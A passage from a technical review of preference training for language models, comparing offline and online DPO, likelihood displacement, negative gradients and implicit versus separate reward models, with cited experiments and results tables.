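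DPO also pushes the winner up while it pushes the loser down. If each complete response had its own score, the side effects of these two pushes on other scores would cancel. Raising the second response while lowering the third would give probabilities of 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03, which takes probability from the most likely response. But a language model writes one token at a time. After the two responses diverge, their tokens follow different prefixes, so the upward push no longer directly offsets the downward one.

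To see what happens in real models, Ren and Sutherland break down the effect of an update on any other response into three factors:

- the probabilities the model currently assigns
- how similar the model's internal gradients are for the two responses
- the direction and strength of the push from the loss

They trained Pythia models of up to 2.8B parameters and Qwen1.5 models of up to 1.8B on 5,000 pairs from public preference data. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked several kinds of response, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected ones.

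In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, supervised fine-tuning steadily raised the probability of the winning response. During offline DPO, all the kinds of response they tracked tended to become less likely, though the loser's probability fell faster than the winner's. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely token at each position in the winning response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Training had made the model more confident in the tokens it already favored, whether or not they were good. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why some models start to repeat phrases.

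Their remedy is to fine-tune on both the winning and the losing responses before DPO, so that the losing ones are no longer so unlikely. At that stage, the extra training made the policy slightly worse: ChatGPT preferred its responses to those of the standard policy 47% of the time. That rose to 65% after two epochs of DPO and 69% after four. With Claude 3 as judge, the win rate peaked at 60%.

Other work focuses on the size of the push. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, traces the squeeze to losing responses that the model already rejects easily. The loss on such a pair is small, but the downward push can still be too large. A method in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) uses prior knowledge to soften the push on the rejected response.

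Online sampling provides a similar safeguard automatically. A policy with the probabilities above would write the third response only a tenth of the time, so the average step would be a tenth as large, and the probabilities would change only to about 0.718, 0.195 and 0.087. The squeeze would still be present, but slight. Online training also stops lowering a bad response's probability once the policy no longer writes it.

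Offline DPO keeps updating on each pair for much longer. With beta at 0.1, the weight on a pair falls from one half to one tenth only when the winner-to-loser probability ratio reaches about 3.5 billion times its starting value. This may explain why offline training still fell behind online training in Tang and colleagues' experiments, even though they had fine-tuned their starting policy on both responses in each pair, much as Ren and Sutherland recommend. The losing responses were likely at first, but repeated updates could have made them unlikely.

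### Pairs that are too similar

A fall in the winner's probability isn't always a problem. Suppose the winners in the dataset have the same distribution as the reference policy's responses. The average log-ratio of the new policy to the reference over those winners is then the negative of a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. Any change to the policy's distribution must therefore lower the winners' average log-probability, even if the change improves the policy.

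Tajwar and colleagues point out that real training rarely meets this condition exactly. The outcome in their experiments depended on the model and the data. Offline DPO made both responses less likely when the pairs came from a single Pythia model. When they trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback, where a pair might contain one response from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, the preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely.

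In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied which responses gain probability when the preferred response loses it, a loss they call *likelihood displacement*. It is benign if the responses that gain are of similar quality to the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Catastrophic cases can occur even with one prompt and one-token responses. In one experiment, models were asked whether they agreed with a statement, then trained with DPO to prefer one answer to another. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten prompts, fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01 during training, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the tokens that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

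A model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden state, and scores each token by taking the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. If the token vectors stay fixed, a training update that favors "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Any component the two vectors share cancels out, including the part that represents a negative answer.

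A two-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Let "No" be (−2, 1), "Never" be (−3, 0) and "Yes" be (2, 1), where the first number represents agreement. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). Adding this difference to the hidden state changes the scores by −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". The model then favours "No" over "Never" more strongly, as intended. But if the starting probabilities were 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", "No" falls to about 0.13 and "Never" to about 0.001, while "Yes" rises to about 0.86.

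For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from the model's hidden states. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden states used to predict the winner's tokens and H_l the same sum for the loser. The *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups that probability rose. Similarity in wording between the two responses in a pair did not predict the drop.

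In the most worrying experiment, the sole goal of training was to make models refuse unsafe requests. For each request, the model wrote two responses, and a judge ranked refusals above compliance. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so a reward model picked the winner. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

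Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusals more than adding an imitation term to the loss did. Training on human-labelled responses from a mix of other models also avoided the problem.

This is a counterexample to the idea that a model's own responses are always safer to train on, because the model wrote both responses in every pair. However, the researchers generated the pairs once, before training. In a fully online run, the policy would soon have written some harmful answers, and the same judge would have ranked them below refusals. Fresh sampling might therefore have corrected the displacement, though the experiment didn't test this.

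### Learning from wrong answers

In mathematics, a program can check which responses are wrong, so the negative signal is more reliable. But lowering the probability of a whole wrong solution can also penalize its correct steps. For example, a solution might get three lines right, make a mistake in the fourth, and then reason correctly from the wrong number.

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, address this by cutting off each wrong solution at its "first pit", the first step from which the model can be expected to reach a wrong answer if it continues. The solution up to and including that step becomes the losing response in a DPO pair. They show that this is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by how much it changes the chance of success.

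In experiments with 7B models trained on problems and solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, ordinary DPO largely stopped improving as more problems were added. Training with the shortened wrong solutions matched the performance of supervised training on eight times as much data. Fine-tuning only on the model's own correct solutions matched supervised training on about twice as much data.

The eightfold saving in data represents a more modest gain in accuracy. The researchers' fitted curves imply that eight times as much data would cut the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on the harder MATH problems. Still, the fine-tuned model generated the wrong solutions before preference training began, so well-chosen negatives can help without continuous sampling.

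Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, went further and trained models only on their mistakes. At each stage, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote eight solutions to each problem. In one run, training raised the probability of the correct solutions and ignored the rest. In another, it lowered the probability of the incorrect solutions and ignored the correct ones. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one attempt was correct:

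| Training signal | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct solutions at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

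Training only on mistakes improved single-attempt accuracy nearly as much as GRPO did, and it preserved the model's ability to find a solution when given many attempts. The AIME results are somewhat uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, so a 6.6-point difference amounts to two problems.

Learning only from mistakes worked because the model could already solve many of the problems. Zhu and colleagues explain that pushing down a wrong token raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, so plausible alternatives gain the most. But as the softmax example shows, an alternative can gain score and still lose probability. Its probability rises reliably only if the wrong token was fairly likely, which is more common when responses are sampled from the current policy. A problem also stops affecting training once the model no longer gets it wrong.

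All these runs sampled responses online, so they don't show that training on mistakes alone would work with a fixed dataset.

The kind of mistake in the bad response also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, and cites earlier evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random errors. This seems to conflict with the finding by Razin and colleagues that pairs of similar responses do the most harm. One possible explanation is that a near miss in mathematics contains a real error, whereas two refusals may not differ in any way that matters. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues got similar results when they chose the winner between two refusals at random.

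### How much of the online advantage does this explain?

Offline and online DPO use the same loss, so the negative gradient can't by itself explain why online DPO does better. It does more to explain how DPO compares with methods that only imitate good responses.

The way negative gradients interact with sampling could still explain much of the gap. Tang and colleagues found that shuffling the data from an online run did much more harm with IPO than with the loss that only imitated winners. Old pairs therefore probably do most of their damage through the negative gradient, and online DPO may do better partly because it avoids this damage.

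Pushing down bad responses can't account for the whole advantage of online training, since online training usually beat offline training even with the imitation loss. With that loss, the advantage must have come from the new responses, their labels or both.

Online training can also repair some of the harm caused by pushing down bad responses. If making one bad response less likely makes another more likely, the policy will start to generate the second one, and a labeller that judges it correctly can then reject it.

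A direct test would keep the dataset fixed and stop lowering the probability of each losing response once the policy had become unlikely to write it. If offline DPO then caught up with online DPO, outdated negative gradients would be the main cause of the gap between them. If most of the gap remained, the new responses sampled during online training would be the better explanation.

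## If sampling adds no new preferences, why does it help?

Stale negative gradients may explain some of the problems with offline training, but they don't explain why training against a reward model often beats training directly on the comparisons used to train that model. Swamy and colleagues examined six possible explanations and, of these, favour the idea that judging a response is easier to learn than writing one.

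### What the data processing inequality rules out

The data processing inequality concerns three quantities, X, Y and Z. If a procedure computes Z from Y without any further access to X, then Z can't contain more information about X than Y does:

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

Here X is what people prefer, Y is the dataset of comparisons, and Z is anything computed from the dataset, such as a reward model or its labels for new responses. The policy's samples add no information about X, because they come from the model's own probabilities. The reward model also draws on the pretrained model it started from, but so does the offline policy.

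Learning to recover from mistakes, another common reason for training online, doesn't obviously apply either. A robot can learn to do this, but a language model that can't delete tokens has less scope to. Swamy and colleagues add that, given the reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling. This is impractical for real text because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁴⁹ possible summaries of 53 tokens.

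The inequality limits information, but not the work a learner must do to use it. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, so learning that they are 89 and 97 adds no information in this sense, but it saves the work of finding them. Sampling could help similarly, by doing computation that the offline method leaves undone.

### Why RLHF and DPO should end at the same policy

The proof by Swamy and colleagues that the two methods are equivalent has two steps. First, DPO and the reward model minimize the same classification loss on the same pairs. If policies and reward models can express the same set of reward functions, they have the same best fit. With beta set to 1, the fitted reward is therefore the DPO policy's implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt:

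$$\hat r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Second, reinforcement learning searches for the policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\hat r}$. Substituting the fitted reward gives $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$, so the second stage returns the policy DPO already found.

The proof needs four assumptions:

- Policies and reward models can express the same reward functions. Using the same network for both doesn't guarantee this, since a reward model outputs one number for a whole response while a policy adds up log-probabilities token by token.
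- Both methods use the same comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry likelihood.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.
- The best policy under the DPO loss, out of all conceivable policies, is one that the network can represent. A version of the theorem with no reference policy doesn't need this assumption.

The equivalence theorem makes no assumption about coverage, but it is consistent with Song and colleagues' proof that online RLHF needs less of it. The drifted policy in the three-response example shows why. It corresponds to a reward model that scores c about 5 points above a and still fits the comparisons of a and b well. Song and colleagues exclude such a model by limiting its scores, which breaks the first assumption above. The theorem shows that the two methods have the same set of best solutions, but not that training will reach the same one with both.

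In the first version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues also give a case in which sampling has no effect on the average update. A method called SPIN trains a model to prefer human-written responses to its own samples. If its loss is linear instead of logistic, the push away from the samples averages out to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

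The average update is then exactly that of supervised fine-tuning. The samples don't change it because the loss treats them all alike. Sampling can help only if something distinguishes good samples from bad ones.

### The experiment

Swamy and colleagues tested the theorem by training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts in up to 53 tokens. The preference data contained about 93,000 comparisons. The offline run used these pairs directly, while the online run used the best and worst of 25 samples according to a reward model trained on the same pairs. GPT-4o judged each summary against one written by a person.

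The second run is called online DPO, but the model wrote all its samples before that stage of training began. By the definitions used here, it is one round of iterative training, so any advantage it has can't come from continually refreshing the samples.

The table gives win rates averaged over three random seeds:

| Training after SFT | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 30.5% |
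| Offline DPO, one epoch | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | not reported |
| One round on the SFT model's samples | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then one round on its samples | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The round of sampling, when started from the SFT model, beat one epoch of offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes, with the same number of updates. With 600 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so seeing the gap at both sizes makes the result considerably more convincing. In the last row, running offline DPO first helped the smaller model but not the larger one.

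The result doesn't seem to be an artifact of the judge. In the first version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also evaluated the policies on the training objective itself, which combines fit to the human comparisons with closeness to the reference policy. A round of sampling after offline DPO improved performance on this objective too.

However, the two runs differed in slightly more than their data. The samples came from the model at a temperature of 0.1, which sharpens its distribution by making likely tokens much more likely. According to the appendix, the online runs rescaled the model's token scores to match this temperature before computing probabilities. If the rescaling applied to the policy being trained as well as to the reference, online training optimized a sharpened version of the policy. This could have given online training a small advantage, because the evaluation used an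 even lower temperature of 0.01.

### Five explanations that fall short

Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues reject this using the information argument alone, since the reward model can only estimate labels for the new samples. I think this is their weakest rejection, because samples that add no information might still make learning easier.

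A second explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference when coverage is poor. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO didn't make it match online methods, and SimPO, which has no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. They also point out that both of their runs used the same regularizer. This point is less persuasive, because the same loss may keep a policy closer to the reference when it trains on its own samples than when it trains on responses from other models.

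Online training might also help by making the optimization problem easier. Both runs use the same loss, so this benefit would have to come from the samples. In some problems, redundant data reduce the computation needed to find a solution, just as filling in extra squares makes a sudoku easier even when the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues also generated and labelled samples for the prompts in the SFT dataset, nearly tripling the training set. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% at 1.4B and from 60.8% to 61.2% at 2.8B. This shows that more samples of the same kind hardly help, but the first 93,000 pairs could already have provided most of the computational benefit.

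The fourth possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. In a maze, for example, a model can learn to recognize a good path just by seeing that people prefer paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall. Learning to walk the maze is harder because the model needs to know which way to turn at every junction. If this caused the gap between online and offline training, narrower data should shrink it. To test this, the researchers built a dataset in which the 1.4B SFT model wrote both responses in each pair and GPT-4o picked the winner. Offline DPO on these pairs scored 56.8%, and a further round on the resulting policy's samples raised that to 65.2%, so the gap seemed to remain.

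But some of those 8.4 points may come from longer training, because this experiment has no two-epoch offline run. A fairer comparison starts both methods from the SFT model. There, the round of sampling scored 58.8%, only 2 points above offline DPO, compared with a 6.4-point difference in the main experiment. Most of the advantage disappeared when the offline pairs also came from the starting model, which suggests that much of it depended on which model generated the responses. The change of labeller complicates this reading, because the offline run now learned directly from GPT-4o's choices and GPT-4o was also the final judge.

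Finally, a separate reward model might generalize better to unfamiliar responses. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the same comparisons and measured the likelihood of the human choices in held-out pairs, where guessing would give 0.5:

| Source of the score | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| The policy's log-probability, trained without a reference | 0.567 | 0.598 |
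| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

They then had each classifier choose the best of up to 25 new samples, and with enough samples the same order emerged. Swamy and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because it doesn't account for why models with the same starting point and data would differ even on familiar kinds of response.

Training settings could be part of the answer. The separate reward model was trained with a learning rate ten times as high as DPO's and batches half as large, so it received twice as many updates per epoch. The researchers chose DPO's low rate because it produced the best policies, but that rate may not have produced the best classifiers.

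### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Factoring 8,633 is harder than checking a proposed factorization. Checking takes one multiplication, but a model writing the factorization must choose the first digit, 8 or 9, before there is any product to check. Swamy and colleagues call this difference in difficulty a *generation-verification gap*. In preference training, the policy generates and the reward model verifies.

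The asymmetry also appears in the mathematics that connects rewards to policies. Converting a policy into its implicit reward requires only adding up log-probabilities. Converting a reward into a policy requires, for every possible next token a after the text s, a sum over all the ways the response could continue. Leaving out the reference policy for simplicity, the sum is

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ s,a}e^{r(y)}$$

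The optimal probability of the next token a is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, so the scores that a language model gives to next tokens serve as Q. DPO uses the same loss as a reward model, but it has to learn Q, which can be much more complicated than the reward r.

The reward model is typically as large as the policy and can represent functions just as complicated, so that still doesn't explain why it should need fewer comparisons. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that neural networks trained by gradient descent learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network could represent both. If the true reward is simple, the first stage will tend to find a simple reward model, and the second stage then returns a policy that is optimal for it. Together, the two stages search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches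 all policies.

Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible policies, of which 2¹⁰⁰ were optimal for a simple reward. Under a standard bound, the number of comparisons needed to choose among candidates grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so searching only those 2¹⁰⁰ policies would take about a tenth as many comparisons as searching them all.

This account is compatible with the data processing inequality. The first stage adds a bias towards simple rewards, which is an assumption about the problem, not extra information about the labellers. Sampling is then used to compute a policy from the reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that if this second stage is exact, and the network can represent the optimal policy for every simple reward, the result is the same as fitting DPO within the narrower set of policies that are optimal for simple rewards. But they know of no practical way to confine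 DPO to that set.

Their evidence that judging summaries is simple comes from varying the size of the reward model. Models of 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters did about equally well at choosing among the same samples, while increasing the size of the policy that wrote the samples did help. This fits the hypothesis but measures simplicity only indirectly. Noisy labels or too few comparisons could have limited the reward models, in which case extra parameters wouldn't help however complicated the reward was. Swamy and colleagues define simplicity by the depth of the circuit needed to compute a function, and they leave measuring it to future work. Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute that the gap in difficulty between generating and judging is why implicit rewards generalize poorly.

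The hypothesis also implies that the gap should vanish with enough data, because the comparisons would then determine the policy everywhere. In the first version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the dataset and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. They infer that closing the gap in summarization would require far more comparisons than the dataset contains. But if online training helps by reducing the data needed, one might expect a larger gap when data are scarce. They suggest that the reward models may have become more complicated as the data grew, which could keep the gap steady but also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since the version submitted to ICLR 2026 omits this experiment and its main comparison shows a gap of only about 6 points.

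### Two tasks where the gap should close

If the hypothesis is right, online training should lose its advantage when writing is no harder than judging. In their first test of this, Swamy and colleagues made writing easier by asking for summaries of at most two words, which take almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, picked the winners and judged the final summaries. Offline DPO raised the 1.4B model's win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and a round of sampling after that raised it only to 23.2%.

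The low win rates don't explain why the gain was so small, because the odds of winning also rose by only about 8%, compared with about 47% for the same step in the ordinary task. But shortening the summaries changes coverage as well as how hard they are to write. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better. A coverage explanation would therefore also predict a smaller gap.

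The samples may also have been too similar to provide much training signal. At a temperature of 0.1, a token that would be half as likely as the most likely token at temperature 1 becomes about a thousandth as likely. If the online run kept the usual temperature of 0.1, many of the 25 summaries for a post were probably identical, especially since two-word summaries have fewer places to differ than longer ones. There would then have been little difference between the best and the worst.

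The second test made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. If the reference is "my boss cut my hours" and the model writes "boss cut hours today", they share three words, which is three quarters of the model's summary and three fifths of the reference, for a combined score of 0.67. The reward model isn't given the reference, so to predict the score exactly it would have to store the reference summary for every post. A policy that stored the same text could copy it out, so writing would be about as easy as judging.

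When ROUGE-L was used both to choose the preferred outputs and to evaluate the final model, offline DPO scored 0.354. Another round of training, this time online with a learned reward model, gave 0.352, while a second epoch of offline DPO gave 0.358. Online training therefore had no advantage, even though there was still some room to improve.

This result may also have a simpler explanation. The exact reference wording for a new post can't be learned from other examples, so the reward model lacks necessary information however much it is trained. Under almost any theory, online training against an inaccurate reward model should fail. The offline run also had unusually good data. Its pairs were the best and worst of 25 samples from the SFT model, ranked by the true score, so they already provided most of what a round of sampling normally does.

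A more discriminating test would vary only how complicated the reward is, while keeping the length and source of the responses and the accuracy of the reward model fixed.

### Evidence from other settings

All these experiments use small, old models and the same collection of Reddit posts. Swamy and colleagues expect larger gaps on tasks that require more planning, such as long conversations or work by AI agents, but didn't test any.

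The replay experiment by Tang and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. The shuffled data carried the proxy model's labels, so offline training used the same learned judgments as online training. If those judgments were all that mattered, shuffling should have made little difference, but it usually made a clear difference with the IPO loss.

Theory offers some independent support. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a way to turn a learned reward into a policy update, cites a proof by Shi and colleagues that training a reward model first can be statistically better when the reward is easier to estimate than the policy. The proof covers deliberately simplified classes of rewards and policies, and *DDO-RM* doesn't present it as a general argument for reward models. A 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, likewise concludes that the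 better method depends on what the models can express, how much data there is and how wrong the assumptions are.

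## Is the gain due to the samples or to the separate reward model?

Unlike offline DPO, most online methods sample new responses from the policy and score them with a separate reward model. Swamy and colleagues added both at once in their main experiment, so the 6-point gain could have come from either. Researchers have now tested each change on its own. Training the policy on a reward model's judgments of the original responses helped, and so did sampling new responses and labeling them with the policy's own implicit reward.

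### Is a separate reward model a better judge?

A reward model and DPO's implicit reward can rank responses differently even when they start from the same network and train on the same pairs. The reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the end of the response, while the implicit reward depends on the probability of each token.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the implicit reward with a separate reward model, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the separate model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the separate model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, but the margin was modest. The implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

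In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and distinguished two kinds of unfamiliar data. One kind has similar content in different words. For general chat, GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the test responses, and for mathematics they used a second set of mathematical comparisons. The other kind is about a different subject, such as code.

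| Training data | Test data | Accuracy of reward model | Accuracy of implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The reward model is not always more accurate than the implicit reward, which did ten points better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. But during online training the policy mostly writes new responses to familiar kinds of prompts, and the reward model is more accurate on those. Lin and colleagues found support for this in a controlled test. They had Llama 3 8B write new responses to UltraFeedback prompts, both before and after iterative DPO, and had GPT-4 compare them. The reward model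 predicted GPT-4's choices better than the implicit reward did.

### Why the implicit reward depends on exact wording

Razin and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which every response is one token and training changes only the last layer of the network. Suppose "Yes" is preferred to "No" in the training data. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the scores of these two tokens, so an update changes only the vectors for "Yes" and "No". The implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Never" stay equal, so the policy ranks them no better than chance. A reward model learns a direction that separates the hidden states for "Yes" and "No". If the hidden state for "Sure" lies on the same side as the one for "Yes", the reward model ranks "Sure" correctly without having trained on it.

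For longer responses, the implicit reward can even move the wrong way. Let v be a token in the preferred response, where the model's next-token probabilities are p, and let u be a token in some other response, where they are q. If the hidden states at the two positions are similar, training on the preferred response changes the other response's reward in proportion to

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[u=v]-p(u)-q(v)+\sum_t p(t)\,q(t)$$

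$\mathbf{1}[u=v]$ is 1 when the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives "great" and "excellent" a probability of one half each at both positions. If both responses contain "great", ρ is 0.5 and the other response's reward rises. If the other response contains "excellent" instead, ρ is −0.5 and its reward falls, although the two words mean much the same thing.

These results assume that the hidden states stay fixed. The analysis of likelihood displacement instead assumes that only the hidden states change, and in that case the relative scores of tokens outside the pair do change. Real training changes both, so the experiments matter more than the proof. In one experiment, the researchers wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained four small models to prefer agreement. The reward model and the implicit reward both ranked the original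 responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward model was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had lowered the implicit reward of the agreeing paraphrases relative to the disagreeing ones.

### Is writing too hard to learn?

Swamy and colleagues argue that DPO does worse because judging a response is easier to learn than writing one. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can recognize good answers without first learning to write them, so a need to learn writing first does not explain why implicit rewards are weak. They multiply the reference policy's probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescale, which makes the implicit reward of every correct response higher than that of every incorrect one by a margin of δ.

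With a margin of 1 and beta at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the new policy solves it only about once in 45,000, even though it can perfectly distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

They also tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every vertex of a graph once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, a 1B Pythia model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. Yet the policy generated no valid cycles, even for graphs it had trained on.

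This is good evidence that difficulty in writing doesn't by itself make implicit rewards inaccurate. But Swamy and colleagues mainly explain the quality of the final policy, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between writing and judging may matter there. The policy in Razin and colleagues' proof is also the one RLHF would aim for if correct responses had a reward of δ and the rest had 0. The proof therefore shows that a policy can judge responses accurately without being able to write correct ones, but not which method trains a policy that writes better responses.

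It also shows only that a good implicit judge exists, so it doesn't test the claim by Swamy and colleagues that DPO needs more comparisons to find a good policy. The Hamiltonian task may be unusually favourable to DPO, because a policy can assign a low probability to an invalid route without any planning, by making each step between unconnected vertices less likely. Few judgments about a summary can be made from such local information.

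### When the policy or the reward model is too limited

The proof that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy assumes that the networks can represent whatever they need to. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop this assumption. They suppose that comparisons are unlimited and optimization is perfect, so that only the limits of the networks matter:

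| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better, and online DPO may not catch up | Either can win |

One of their constructions shows how DPO can fail when the policy is limited. Two responses have a reward of 12 and a third has a reward of 0. The reference policy makes all three equally likely, and beta is 1. The policy has a single parameter x, restricted to between −4 and 4, which gives the responses softmax scores of x/2, −x/2 and 0. The bad response can only become less likely if one of the good responses becomes more likely than the other.

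| | First good response | Second good response | Bad response | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (x = 4) | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 9.93 |
| DPO (x = 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 8.00 |

RLHF can equally well end at x = −4. DPO stays at zero because comparing the first good response with the bad one pushes x up, while comparing the second with the bad one pushes it down equally. Comparing the two good responses pulls x back to zero. New samples don't change this. If x rises a little, the policy samples the first response more often, which strengthens the upward push, but the pull back to zero is still stronger. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO remains stuck even with a sampler designed to make online DPO follow the RLHF objective more closely.

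Fresh samples can help even when the reward model is as limited as the policy. Suppose the rewards are 24, 12 and 0, and both networks have the same restriction as before. RLHF and offline DPO then both reach an x of about 1.5 and a value of 15.6, while online DPO reaches x = 4 and a value of 20.3. As x rises, the second response becomes rare in the samples, so comparisons of it with the bad response no longer keep x low. This example shows that sampling can be valuable without a separate reward model. But the labels for the new samples come from the true preferences, so the example doesn't explain why sampling helps when all the labels come from a model trained on old data.

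A reward model may also need fewer comparisons than DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model can learn this rule directly, but a policy choosing the first token must also account for the rewards available afterward, which can depend on every feature. With n comparisons, the squared error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n for the reward model, but no faster than d/n for DPO. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants.

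That figure is optimistic, because it requires the reward model to find the best set of k features, and searching over such sets soon becomes impractical. The error bound for a practical method shrinks only as $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound on DPO's error also applies only when n is at least about d², where the practical method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. The proof supports the claim that simple rewards can be easier to learn than policies, but it doesn't establish a large saving in ordinary training.

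Experiments with GPT-2 Large on safety data broadly agree with the theory. Restricting the policy by freezing half its layers favored RLHF, while restricting the reward model favored DPO. The separate reward model also gained an advantage over DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell from 9,000 to 1,000.

### Adding a reward model to offline training

If a separate reward model is a better judge, offline training might benefit from its judgments without any new responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested this with a method called DP3O. They train a reward model on the pairs, use it to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that each winner really is better, and then train the policy to match these estimates. This is a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's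 outputs. The loss for each pair is

$$-\,q\log p_\theta-(1-q)\log(1-p_\theta), \qquad q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives to the winner being better. With α at 1, this is ordinary DPO. With α at 0, the policy learns only from the reward model's estimates.

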